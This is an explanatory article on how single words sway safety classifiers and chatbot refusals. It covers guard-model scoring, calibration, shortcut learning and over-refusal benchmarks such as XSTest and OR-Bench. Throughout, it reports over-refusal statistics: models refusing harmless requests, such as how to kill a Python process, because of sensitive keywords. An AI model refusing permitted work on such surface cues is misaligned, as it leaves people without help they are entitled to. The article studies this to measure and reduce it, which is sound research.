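# Single-Token Sensitivity in Safety Classifiers and Refusal Behavior

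## Safety classifiers, refusals and one-word changes

Single-token sensitivity is how much an AI system's decision to allow or refuse a text depends on one word in it. The questions "How do I blow up a balloon?" and "How do I blow up a house?" differ only in their last word. A chatbot should answer the first and, in most settings, decline the second. A demolition contractor might ask the second in good faith, but a general-purpose assistant cannot verify this. Some dependence on single words is therefore necessary. It becomes a fault when the decision depends on a word or phrase that does not establish what the person wants. For example, a system that reacts to every use of "blow up" will also refuse the balloon question.

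Language models process text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Most experiments on this subject change one word, which may be one token or several. Even a doubled space can change the token sequence, though it makes no difference to a human reader.

### Two systems that can turn a request down

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a separate model that labels a prompt, a response or an action safe or unsafe. The chat model writes the answers and has also learned in training to refuse some requests. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two work together. The classifier checks the user's prompt and the chat model's response, and the service rejects the prompt or blocks the response if the classifier labels it unsafe. The balloon question therefore gets an answer only if the classifier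 passes the question, the chat model doesn't refuse and the classifier passes the response, and one word can stop the exchange at any of these steps.

A classifier makes a false positive when it labels a safe text unsafe, and a false negative when it labels an unsafe text safe. The matching errors of a chat model are over-refusal, declining a harmless request, and under-refusal, complying with a request it should decline. *Say No Too Often* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over-refusal, attributes it to overly conservative safety training and lists separate metrics for the two errors. The metrics have to be separate because a model can eliminate under-refusal by refusing every request, or over-refusal by refusing none.

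### Score, threshold and log-odds

Many guard models are language models whose verdict is simply the next token they produce. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, set out the calculation for their own guard. Before the model emits its first token, it computes a logit, a raw number, for every token it could emit. The software keeps only the logits of "safe" and "unsafe" and turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

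p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

If p reaches a threshold, the verdict is "unsafe". Wang and Li suggest a threshold of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, depending on how cautious the operator wants to be. A lower threshold catches more unsafe texts but also flags more harmless ones.

The effect of a single word is easier to follow in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). For the formula above, the log-odds are z_unsafe minus z_safe. They are zero at a score of 0.5, negative below it and positive above it. Suppose a word adds 0.2 to the log-odds of any text that contains it, and the threshold is 0.5. In a text with a score of 0.48, the word raises the log-odds from −0.08 to +0.12. The score becomes 0.53, and the verdict changes from safe to unsafe. In a text with a score of 0.02, the same word raises the log-odds from −3.89 to −3.69. The score becomes about 0.024, and the verdict remains safe.

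Whether a text flips depends on how far the word moves its score and how close the score was to the threshold. With a push of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5, only texts scoring between 0.45 and 0.50 flip. Moving the threshold shifts this fragile band to different texts. At a threshold of 0.3, the band runs from 0.26 to 0.30.

Liu and colleagues ran an extreme test of how much one token can shift the scores of six guard models that classify prompts. They gave each model a prompt consisting of a single space, then one consisting of the single token "unsafe", and recorded the probability it gave to the label "safe". The table restates their figures as unsafe scores and adds the shift in log-odds.

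| Guard model | Unsafe score, a space | Unsafe score, the token "unsafe" | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 24.5% | 81.8% | +2.6 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 1.1% | 16.5% | +2.9 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 9.5% | 46.9% | +2.1 |
| Aegis-Guard-D | 70.6% | 90.5% | +1.4 |
| Aegis-Guard-P | 46.9% | 83.5% | +1.7 |
| WildGuard | 0.5% | 8.0% | +2.9 |

At a threshold of 0.5, only Llama-Guard and Aegis-Guard-P change their verdict. Llama-Guard2 and WildGuard move furthest but still label the token safe, because they started so far below the threshold. Aegis-Guard-D already labels the blank space unsafe. Liu and colleagues conclude that a lone "unsafe" can make many guard models confidently predict "unsafe", which is somewhat stronger than these figures support, since half of the six models still label the token safe. The test also strongly favours a large shift, because the token has no sentence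 around it to dilute its effect and is itself the name of the label. An ordinary word in an ordinary question probably moves the score much less.

A guard model's score is better understood as a position on that model's own scale than as a probability of harm. A score of 0.48 means a 48 percent chance that the text is harmful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is correct. Liu and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and on prompts even the best guard model, WildGuard, was off by 14.4 percentage points. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) adds that a guard model can rank texts well around its threshold and still attach unreliable probabilities to them.

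Safety classifiers' scores tend to be extreme. Liu and colleagues found that most predictions by Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90 and 100 percent. At 90 percent confidence, a one-word change must shift the score by more than 2.2 log-odds to cross the 0.5 threshold and flip the verdict. A low flip rate may therefore mean that a classifier is insensitive to single words, or merely that few of the test texts lay near its threshold. Distinguishing between these explanations requires the scores, not just the verdicts.

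### Refusal as a rate

A chat model picks each token of its reply at random according to the probabilities it has computed, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same prompt can therefore get an answer on one try and a refusal on the next. Chat models do not normally output a refusal score, so researchers measure refusal as a rate over repeated samples. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) collect ten replies to each prompt in most of their tests and count a reply as a refusal if the assistant declines the user's request in any sentence.

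*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) shows that whether a model refuses can vary between runs of the same prompt. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four chat models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, twenty times each, at four temperatures. A judge model labeled every reply as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of prompts got more than one kind of reply. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label 92.5 percent of the time. Even at temperature zero, where sampling should be deterministic, 5 to 12 percent of prompts changed label between runs. Larsen traces this to rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistent judging.

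Requests that touched on copyright were by far the least stable, while requests about self-harm hardly varied. Prompts with overt harm words such as "bomb" were slightly more stable than the rest, though Larsen presents that correlation as exploratory. The pattern resembles the classifier's fragile band. If the model refuses a prompt about half the time, a change in wording can raise or lower the refusal rate, but a prompt that it refuses every time can be changed a good deal before the rate visibly drops.

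If the answer changes after a one-word edit, and each wording was tried only once, that is weak evidence that the word mattered. When a model refuses a prompt with probability p, the chance that exactly one of two independent replies to that same prompt is a refusal is 2p(1 − p). That is 18 percent at a refusal rate of 90 percent, and 50 percent at a refusal rate of 50 percent. Ten samples per wording give a better estimate, but at a refusal rate of 50 percent the standard error is still about 16 percentage points, so small effects show up only in averages over many prompts.

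### Four kinds of small edit

A flip is a change of verdict between two versions of a text, and the flip rate is the share of texts that flip under a given edit. Larsen uses the same term for prompts that change label between samples even though the text is unchanged. Whether a flip counts as an error depends on what the edit did to the meaning.

| Edit | Example, starting from "How do I blow up a balloon?" | Should the verdict change? |
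|---|---|---|
| Meaning changed | "balloon" becomes "house" | Yes |
| Meaning preserved | "blow up" becomes "inflate" | No |
| Irrelevant word added | "compass" at the end | No |
| Placebo edit | a second space between two words | No |

When an edit turns a harmless request into a harmful one, a classifier errs if its verdict stays the same. A classifier that labels both the balloon request and the house request safe is too insensitive to the noun, and one that labels both unsafe is probably reacting to the verb. Both would look robust if we counted only how often verdicts flip, without considering how the edit changed the request.

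Someone has to check that an edit meant to preserve meaning does so. Few synonyms are perfect, and a replacement that sounds milder may also describe a milder act. Added words raise a different problem, because a reader may take a stray word at the end of a question as part of the request. "Compass" after a question about balloons is irrelevant, but a reader could take a violent word in the same place as a clumsy clarification.

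A placebo edit carries no content, so any flips it causes measure the system's noise, which is not always negligible. *perturber* (2026), a paper on software for making small text changes, reports that language models switched from a right to a wrong answer on some multiple-choice questions when the only change was a doubled space. These are selected cases from a general question-answering test, so they show that such flips happen but not how often they happen in safety verdicts. The paper also shows that averages can hide flips. Swapping in easily confused words changed about fifty of each model's answers, but accuracy stayed almost the same because the newly right and newly wrong answers cancelled out.

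The baseline is the rate at which placebo edits, such as an extra space, flip verdicts. If a synonym flips 5 percent of verdicts and an extra space flips 4 percent, the synonym's meaning and associations explain at most a small part of its effect. For a chat model, resampling the unedited prompt also gives a baseline, and Zhang and colleagues do this alongside their edited prompts. A deterministic classifier returns the same score for the same text, so a placebo edit is more useful there.

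### From toxicity filters to chat models

The problem is older than chatbots. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier for toxic comments developed at Jigsaw, a Google unit. Human raters had labelled its training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, as toxic or non-toxic. Early versions of the classifier gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

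The cause was in the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. About 9.6 percent of the comments in a held-out sample were toxic. If that share holds for the whole collection, Bayes' rule implies that about 58 percent of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A classifier that had learned only this frequency would add about 2.5 to the log-odds of toxicity when a comment contained the word, enough to move an average comment above a threshold of 0.5. Later work calls this kind of word a shortcut feature, a surface cue that predicts the label in the training data without determining the correct answer.

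To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues wrote harmless sentence templates ("I am ...") and toxic ones ("I hate all ...") and filled them with different identity terms. This produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic, in which the correct label depended only on the template. They then computed false positive and false negative rates for each term and added up their differences from the overall rates. To reduce these differences, they added 4,620 presumably non-toxic passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen so that the affected terms were no more common in toxic text than in the data overall. The spread in false positive rates fell by 29 percent, and accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. Adding the same number of random passages did not help, so the improvement depended on which words the added passages contained. Considerable differences between terms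 remained.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea from identity terms to a wider range of language. It is a test suite for hate speech detectors, with 3,728 short cases in 29 functional tests that each check one ability, such as handling negation. Eleven of the tests contain harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones. For example, changing "hate" to "love" in "I hate immigrants" reverses the correct verdict. Five annotators checked every case, and the suite includes only those that at least four labeled as intended.

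Röttger and colleagues tested four detectors, including Perspective, Jigsaw's commercial moderation service, with its threshold at 50 percent. Perspective caught 98.6 percent of explicit statements of hatred towards a group but cleared only 54 percent of positive statements about the same groups. It correctly classified only 3.8 percent of sentences that negate a hateful claim, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", so the negation had almost no effect on its classifications. Another service, SiftNinja, got 96.2 percent of the negated sentences right, but mainly because it flagged so little. It recognised only 9 percent of the hateful cases in the suite. Röttger and colleagues concluded that all four detectors were overly sensitive to particular keywords in at least some contexts.

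Chat models later showed the same pattern in their refusals. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found it with harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Models have since improved on such questions, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page now lists the benchmark as saturated, but single words still affect refusals. In eight chat models, Zhang and colleagues increased refusal by adding a harm word unrelated to the request, and reduced it by replacing one ordinary word with a synonym. Replacing an inert word changed almost nothing, so the act of editing is unlikely to explain these effects. All eight are open models with no more than 27 billion parameters, so the largest commercial systems may respond less strongly, or to different words.

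## When a flipped verdict is evidence of a shortcut

When one word reverses a verdict, people usually suspect that the system has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the training pictures, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could sort these pictures correctly by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position. It learned position, and its performance fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

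New pictures with the same layout would not have exposed the problem, because all three rules give the right answer on them. Safety classifiers are hard to test for the same reason. If nearly every training prompt with the word "kill" is harmful, a rule about the word and a rule about the purpose of the request will give the same verdict on almost every test prompt from the same collection. The rules differ on prompts that the collection lacks, such as a question about killing a Python process.

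### Why training favours simple cues

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complex ones, which is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) demonstrates it with synthetic data in which one simple feature and several complex ones all predict the label. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the trained networks' performance to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones made no difference. The bias is often useful, since simple rules tend to generalise well. But *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that it can do harm if one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's, even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut.

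Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, apply the idea to safety training. They split a prompt X into two parts, X = (C, S). C is the intent, which determines whether the request is harmful. S consists of spurious cues, such as sensitive keywords and the standard formatting around a chat message, which accompany refusals in the training data but do not determine harm. They then analyse a simplified model that predicts the target response as a weighted sum:

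Ŷ = θ_C · C + θ_S · S

Training changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error times the value of its feature. Intent takes many forms, so C varies widely between prompts and the updates to θ_C are noisy. The cue looks almost the same every time, so the updates to θ_S are consistent and θ_S grows first.

Whether training keeps adjusting θ_C depends on the target responses. Mathematics problems have many different answers, which a constant cue cannot predict, so an error remains and the updates continue. In safety training the target is often a stock refusal, which the cue can predict without C. As the error shrinks towards zero, so do the updates to θ_C. The model stops learning about intent because the cue already predicts the right answer, an effect called gradient starvation.

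Liu, Sun and colleagues call this analysis heuristic, and it simplifies a great deal. It treats S as practically constant, so it cannot represent a word that occurs in only some prompts. If the training data also include harmless requests that contain the keyword and get helpful answers, the keyword no longer predicts a refusal and the error persists. The analysis gives a reason to expect shortcuts when such examples are missing, but it does not imply that safety training must produce them.

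### Is every correlation between a word and a label an artifact?

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes the strictest position, arguing that no single word in a language understanding task should carry any information about the correct label. With two labels, this means p(y | x) = 0.5 for every word x. The paper calls tasks that meet this condition competency problems. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but a competent reader knows that it also appears in negated and sarcastic sentences, and judges by how the words combine. On this view, a correlation between "kill" and the label "harmful" is an artifact even if it holds in real traffic.

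Gardner and colleagues also model how such artifacts arise. Suppose that people who create a dataset reject a fraction r of the examples in which a certain word appears with the label 0, and draw new examples instead. Among the examples with that word, the share with the label 1 becomes 1/(2 − r). If they reject half, the share is 67 percent instead of 50. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't correct the imbalance. It only makes the imbalance easier to detect, as their test statistic shows:

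z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of examples with the word, p̂ is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias. If 55 percent of the examples have the label and we would expect 50, then z is 1 when n is 100 and 10 when n is 10,000. So in a very large training set, even a slight imbalance counts as an artifact.

These imbalances do affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single words, with no other text, to a model trained on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with the highest z for that label than for words with the lowest. On a dataset about a hundred times smaller, the difference was only 2 points. Gardner and colleagues caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the same words in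 a sentence.

Three papers from 2022 object to the definition, mainly because it treats words that play different roles as the same. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers restaurant reviews in which people happen to like the pizza and dislike the sushi. "Pizza" then correlates with positive sentiment, although replacing it with "sushi" in a review leaves the sentiment unchanged. Replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses the sentiment, yet "pizza" and "amazing" violate the condition equally. The condition can also hold when a label depends heavily on single words. If "is great", "isn't great", "is awful" and "isn't awful" are equally common, no word correlates with sentiment, but changing one word reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that correlations alone cannot identify the spurious words, and that doing so requires knowledge of the task.

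Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, question whether removing the correlations would help. Balancing single words across labels leaves correlations between pairs of words and labels, and balancing every combination leaves a model nothing to learn. They also argue that readers need default meanings when a text gives little context. For example, someone who asks who the president is, without naming a year, means the current one. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where the default does harm, and this exception covers the high toxicity scores for "I am a gay man". When there is too little context, they would often prefer a model to abstain or ask, as a chat model could do with the question about blowing up a house.

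The most useful distinction for safety systems is between a word's probability of necessity and its probability of sufficiency, which *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) applies to spurious features. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if another fitting word replaced this one. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, because a reader needs it to judge the sentence but also needs the other words. "House" in the question about blowing up a house is a word of this kind. A classifier should react to it, and is wrong only if it ignores the rest of the sentence.

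This objection seems right for safety filters. Gardner and colleagues meant their condition for testing whether a machine understands language, and they accept that the correlation with "amazing" helps someone who only wants to classify reviews accurately. The operator of a filter mostly wants accurate verdicts too.

### Words as evidence of intent

The strongest argument against treating a flipped verdict as evidence of a shortcut is that words are evidence of what people want. Suppose that 1 percent of requests are harmful, and that a certain word occurs in 40 percent of harmful requests and 2 percent of harmless ones. In 100,000 requests, the word would appear in 400 harmful requests and 1,980 harmless ones, so a request containing it would have about a 17 percent chance of being harmful, compared with 1 percent for requests overall.

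| | With the word | Without the word |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 400 | 600 |
| Harmless requests | 1,980 | 97,020 |
| Chance of harm | 16.8% | 0.6% |

The word raises the chance of harm from 1 percent to about 17 percent. If the operator considers missing a harmful request ten times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the threshold with the lowest expected loss is 1/11, or about 9 percent. A classifier whose only input is whether the word is present should therefore flag every request that contains it, even though 83 percent of those requests will be harmless. Removing the word flips the verdict, but the classifier has still weighted the word correctly.

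Training data can make a classifier overestimate harm without creating a shortcut. If half of the requests in the training set are harmful, a training request containing the same word has a 95 percent chance of being harmful. In both settings the word adds ln(20), or about 3.0, to the log-odds. The classifier has learned the right weight for the word but the wrong base rate, and its developers can correct that by adjusting the scores or the threshold.

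This defence has a limit, because real classifiers process the whole text. Suppose the word is "kill", and a reference to a computer process appears in 30 percent of the harmless requests with the word but only 0.1 percent of the harmful ones. Of the 2,380 requests in the left-hand column, 594 harmless ones and, on average, 0.4 harmful ones contain both. The chance that a request with both is harmful is 0.07 percent, far below the threshold. A classifier that still flags these requests is failing to use evidence in the text.

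### Does the word still matter once the meaning is settled?

We can therefore test for a shortcut by using texts in which everything apart from the word already settles what the person wants. If the word still changes the verdict, it has more influence than its value as evidence can justify.

The right test depends on the word's role. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that should not affect the label, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse it. Replacing "kill" with "stop" in a question about a Python process is an invariance test, and any change of verdict counts against the system. An invariance test doesn't work for a necessary word, because changing the word should change the verdict. Joshi and colleagues recommend keeping such a word and varying the context to see whether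 the word alone is sufficient for the model's verdict.

Liu, Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite 150 harmful prompts as harmless requests that kept the sensitive words, for example by asking about defence instead of attack. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning for safety refused 98.7 percent of the harmful prompts and 94.7 percent of the harmless ones. Nearly every verdict should have changed, so the model was making very little use of the context.

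The result has two weaknesses. On the harmless prompts, any answer short of full compliance counted as a refusal. The study also had no comparison set of harmless prompts without the sensitive words, so part of the 94.7 percent may reflect a general tendency to refuse. The model did not refuse everything, though, since it still solved 92 percent of the problems in a mathematics test.

The choice of contexts also affects the result. Joshi and colleagues tested a language model on pairs of sentences that shared most of their words, where a shortcut would be to assume that the second sentence follows from the first. When it did not, the model was right 56 percent of the time in one test set and 94 percent in another. The harder set relied on constructions rare in the training data, such as the passive voice, so some of the errors may have come from unfamiliar grammar instead of shared words.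 Similarly, a chat model might refuse a harmless request containing a sensitive word because it does not recognise the profession or software that makes the request harmless.

### Other explanations for a flip

Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers never to credit a network with a high-level ability if shortcut learning would explain the result. This guards against reading too much into correct verdicts. Flipped verdicts are also easy to overinterpret, because at least four things other than a shortcut can cause them.

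| Explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The text was close to the threshold | Compare the shift in score with the shift from neutral edits to the same text |
| The verdict varies at random | Repeat the unedited text and make placebo edits |
| The edit changed the meaning | Have independent readers compare the two versions |
| The policy is deliberately broad | Judge the text by the written policy, and repeat the test under a stricter or more lenient one |

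A little legitimate evidence is enough to flip the verdict on a borderline text. But if replacing "stop" with "kill" adds 2.0 to the log-odds for the Python question, while other neutral verbs add about 0.1, the position of the threshold cannot explain the difference.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) provide a template for the other three controls in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*. They asked language models to judge whether AI agents had complied with a written safety policy, then changed its wording and counted how many verdicts flipped. They edited the policy rather than the text under review, but the same controls work for both.

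To measure noise, they ran each unedited prompt three times at temperature zero and subtracted the rate of disagreement between runs from the flip rate. GPT-5.4-mini looked like the least stable of their four main judges before this correction, but its remaining flip rate was too small to distinguish from zero.

To check whether the meaning had changed, three annotators compared each pair of policies on six points, including scope, exceptions and burden of proof. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three agreed that all six points were unchanged. Of the rewrites meant to be equivalent, 97 percent met this standard on the first attempt.

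Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one to see how strongly the judges responded to the policy itself. Between 32 and 71 percent of the four judges' verdicts flipped, almost all from unsafe to safe. Those flips are correct, but someone who tests a filter without knowing its policy could mistake them for a shortcut. For instance, a homework service for children may block every mention of weapons on purpose. People may think that policy too broad, but the flips it causes do not show that the classifier misunderstood anything. Weng and colleagues also used human labels made under strict and lenient standards to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones, because flips on clear cases are the hardest to justify when the new policy is equivalent to the old one.

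A change of meaning is especially hard to rule out when the edit adds a word. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that their main test model almost never refused and appended the words that most increased refusal. In 98.6 percent of the resulting refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it was responding to a different request from the one the experimenters intended. In a related test on harmful prompts, the same model could usually identify a stray word at the end when asked in a separate chat, yet the word still increased refusal. Replacing a word with a checked synonym avoids the ambiguity and gives cleaner evidence of a shortcut.

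### Evidence from training and from broken correlations

If the verdict still flips under these controls, the word has more influence than its meaning justifies. Showing that the system learned this as a shortcut also requires evidence about its training.

A matching correlation in the training data is one piece of evidence for a shortcut. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), for example, links an error in guard models to a training set in which no response containing a refusal was labeled "harmful". A correlation is weak evidence by itself, because a large dataset contains detectable correlations for many words and a model need not rely on all of them. Failing to find one counts against a shortcut, but only if the researchers can inspect all the data the model learned from.

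Changing the correlation, retraining the model and checking whether its behaviour follows gives stronger evidence. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes such an experiment with 256 harmful queries and five keywords, including "kill" and "steal". In each of five versions of the training data, only the responses to queries with one chosen keyword, about 51 responses, contained an explicit refusal. The others gave only the reasons for not helping. The trained models complied less often with harmless queries containing the chosen keyword, while compliance with other queries stayed largely the same. The training queries were identical in every version, so the placement of the explicit refusals must have caused the difference.

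The remaining evidence of a shortcut is that the model fails on data in which the word no longer predicts the label. Small edits to existing examples can produce such data, but Gardner and colleagues calculate, under assumptions they admit are unrealistic, that the edits remove word correlations only if they reverse the correct label about half the time. Two existing datasets fit this prediction. In a set of yes-or-no questions, the edits typically reversed the label 43 percent of the time, and most of the correlations disappeared. In a set of film reviews, the edits always reversed the label, and the edited reviews had much the same correlations as the originals.

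If a safety test contains only pairs in which removing "kill" makes a harmful request harmless, a classifier that just looks for "kill" will get every pair right, and the test won't reveal the shortcut. The test also needs harmless requests that contain the word and harmful ones that don't. A classifier that relies on the word will flag the harmless requests (false positives) and pass the harmful ones (false negatives).

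## Benchmarks of over-refusal and under-refusal

A refusal benchmark is a collection of prompts, each labeled by whether a model should answer it. Researchers send the prompts to a model, then count the harmless ones it declined and the harmful ones it answered. They can learn little from these counts about the model's reliance on single words unless the harmful and harmless prompts contain the same sensitive words. Benchmarks differ widely in how much these words overlap.

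### Pairs that share a sensitive word

Röttger and colleagues designed XSTest so that its harmful and harmless questions share most of their words. They wrote 250 harmless questions, 25 for each of ten ways a harmless question can resemble a harmful one. Some contain a word with two meanings, like "coke", or a figure of speech, like "killing time". Others name a harmless target (weeds), a harmless setting (a video game) or someone whose details are public or fictional. The rest ask about definitions, historical facts or nonsensical discrimination, such as why white grapes should not have children.

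The researchers then edited the questions as little as possible to make them harmful, which gave 200 contrasts. There are fewer contrasts than harmless questions because, in the types about discrimination and privacy, one harmful question is the contrast for two harmless ones. Three of the researchers labelled the models' replies by hand, with two people reading each reply. They counted a reply as a partial refusal if it mixed refusal with an answer, for example by calling it unsafe to kill time at an airport and then suggesting ways to pass the time.

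| Model (2023) | Harmless: full refusal | Harmless: partial refusal | Harmful: full refusal | Harmful: partial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% | 2% |

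A system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer places before the conversation. In both open models, a system prompt that stressed safety increased refusals of harmless and harmful questions alike.

Sensitive words probably caused many of the refusals of harmless questions in XSTest. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that were harmless because of their setting, although it mostly recognised the setting. When a question used a figure of speech, it often refused the literal meaning first and then answered the actual question. But every harmless question in XSTest contains a sensitive word or phrase, so a general readiness to refuse could also explain some of these refusals.

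In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) extended the design in XSB, a benchmark of 340 harmless and 240 harmful prompts of twelve types. They used language models to draft the prompts, then filtered and corrected them. The new types include role play and harmless tasks involving a dangerous sentence, such as translating it. Each prompt has a "Focus" label that lists the words likely to cause a refusal, so researchers can check whether those words are responsible.

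DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9 percent of XSB's harmless prompts, and Llama 3.3 refused 5.4 percent. Qwen2-VL, a model for images and text, had the highest rate, which is 27.4 percent in the paper's breakdown by prompt type but 57.2 percent in the accompanying text. It also refused the largest share of harmful prompts, about 91 percent, compared with 81 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

### Why totals can hide a keyword filter

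Suppose a test consists of 100 minimal pairs, each with a harmless and a harmful request that share a keyword, and every pair has a different keyword. One system looks only at the keyword and refuses half of the keywords. It either refuses or accepts both requests in a pair, so it scores 50 percent on the harmless requests and 50 percent on the harmful ones, but never gets both requests in a pair right. A second system flips a coin for every request. On average, it also scores 50 percent on each kind of request, but it gets both requests right in 25 of the pairs.

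More generally, let a be the share of harmless requests that a system answers and b the share of harmful requests that it refuses. The share of pairs in which it gets both right must lie between these limits:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ pairs right ≤ min(a, b)

When each harmless prompt is paired with a harmful one that shares its keyword, a system gets a pair right if it answers the harmless prompt and refuses the harmful one. If a is the share of harmless prompts it answers and b is the share of harmful prompts it refuses, then a + b is always 1 for a system that reads only the keyword, whichever keywords it refuses. A system with a and b both at 70 percent could get anywhere from 40 to 70 percent of the pairs right. This range is narrow only when a or b is close to 0 or 100 percent. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully answered 40.4 percent of XSTest's harmless questions and fully refused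 99.5 percent of the harmful ones, so it would have got about 40 percent of the pairs right if every question had its own counterpart.

Benchmarks usually report only the total over-refusals and under-refusals. Scoring prompts in pairs would use the same replies and would distinguish a keyword filter from a model that refuses at random. However, this requires pairs of prompts that share a keyword, which most of the larger collections don't have.

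### Prompts written by language models

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) built the OKTest benchmark from sensitive words in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*. They listed more than a thousand such words, had GPT-4 write harmless questions containing them, and checked the questions by hand. OKTest has 300 test questions and 50 more in reserve. Seven models refused between 7 percent (Mistral 7B) and 57 percent (Llama 2 13B) of the questions, with GPT-4 judging which replies were refusals. OKTest has no harmful questions, so it can't show whether a model refuses too little. Mistral 7B has the best score on it, but the same version fully refused fewer than a quarter of XSTest's harmful questions.

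Shi and colleagues also took factual questions that none of the models refused and replaced one random word in each with a placeholder named after a harmful word. On one set, Llama 2 7B then refused every question and GPT-4 refused 10 percent. The notation is so unlike ordinary writing that a model could take it for an attempt to hide something, so these rates may be a poor guide to how models treat the same words in a normal sentence.

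*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the whole process of writing and checking prompts. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, generated 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy. After duplicates were removed, Mixtral rewrote each remaining prompt as five that should be harmless but look likely to cause a refusal. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. If they voted that it was unsafe, a model without safety moderation answered it, and the prompt still counted as harmless if the judges found the answer safe.

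OR-Bench contains 80,000 harmless prompts produced by automatic rewriting. Its Hard-1K subset consists of about 1,000 of these prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. Another 600 toxic prompts are included to detect models that answer everything. PHTest, which An and colleagues published in the same year, also relies on automatic rewriting but tailors its prompts to particular models.

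Cui and colleagues found that models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless prompts in Hard-1K, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models. For instance, the last of three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 12.7 percent of Hard-1K, down from 57.4 percent for the first, but it refused only 62 percent of the toxic prompts.

OR-Bench is less useful for studying the effect of single words, because the rewriting that makes a prompt harmless also changes its vocabulary. In one of the paper's examples, a question about killing someone becomes a request for help with a realistic-looking prop knife for a play, so a filter that looked only for "kill" would classify both correctly.

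### Prompts fitted to each model

Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, instead look for the words that trouble each particular model. They sampled 30,000 prompts from existing datasets, recorded which ones the model refused and trained a small classifier to predict its decisions. They then estimated how much each token contributes to a predicted refusal, using a method called integrated gradients:

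IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here x is the prompt in numerical form, x′ is a neutral baseline and F is the predicted chance of refusal. The formula adds up how strongly the prediction responds to token i as the input changes gradually from the baseline to the prompt. Pu and colleagues divide the result by the token's frequency in English so that common words do not dominate.

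GPT-4o-mini then writes a new harmless prompt around the three highest-scoring tokens. If the small classifier predicts a refusal, the prompt joins the collection and becomes a starting point for further prompts. Each token can be used at most 50 times, which keeps the collection varied. The resulting benchmark, OVERBENCH, contains 450,000 prompts for 25 models, and its Hard subset contains 30,000 prompts that at least five models refused.

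Models from the same family tended to react to the same tokens. In the Qwen and Gemma families, these included "sneak" and "ians", the ending of many names for groups of people. Unlike the totals from the other benchmarks, these results provide evidence about particular tokens, but the evidence is indirect. The scores come from the small classifier rather than the model itself, and each new prompt contains many other words that could have caused the refusal.

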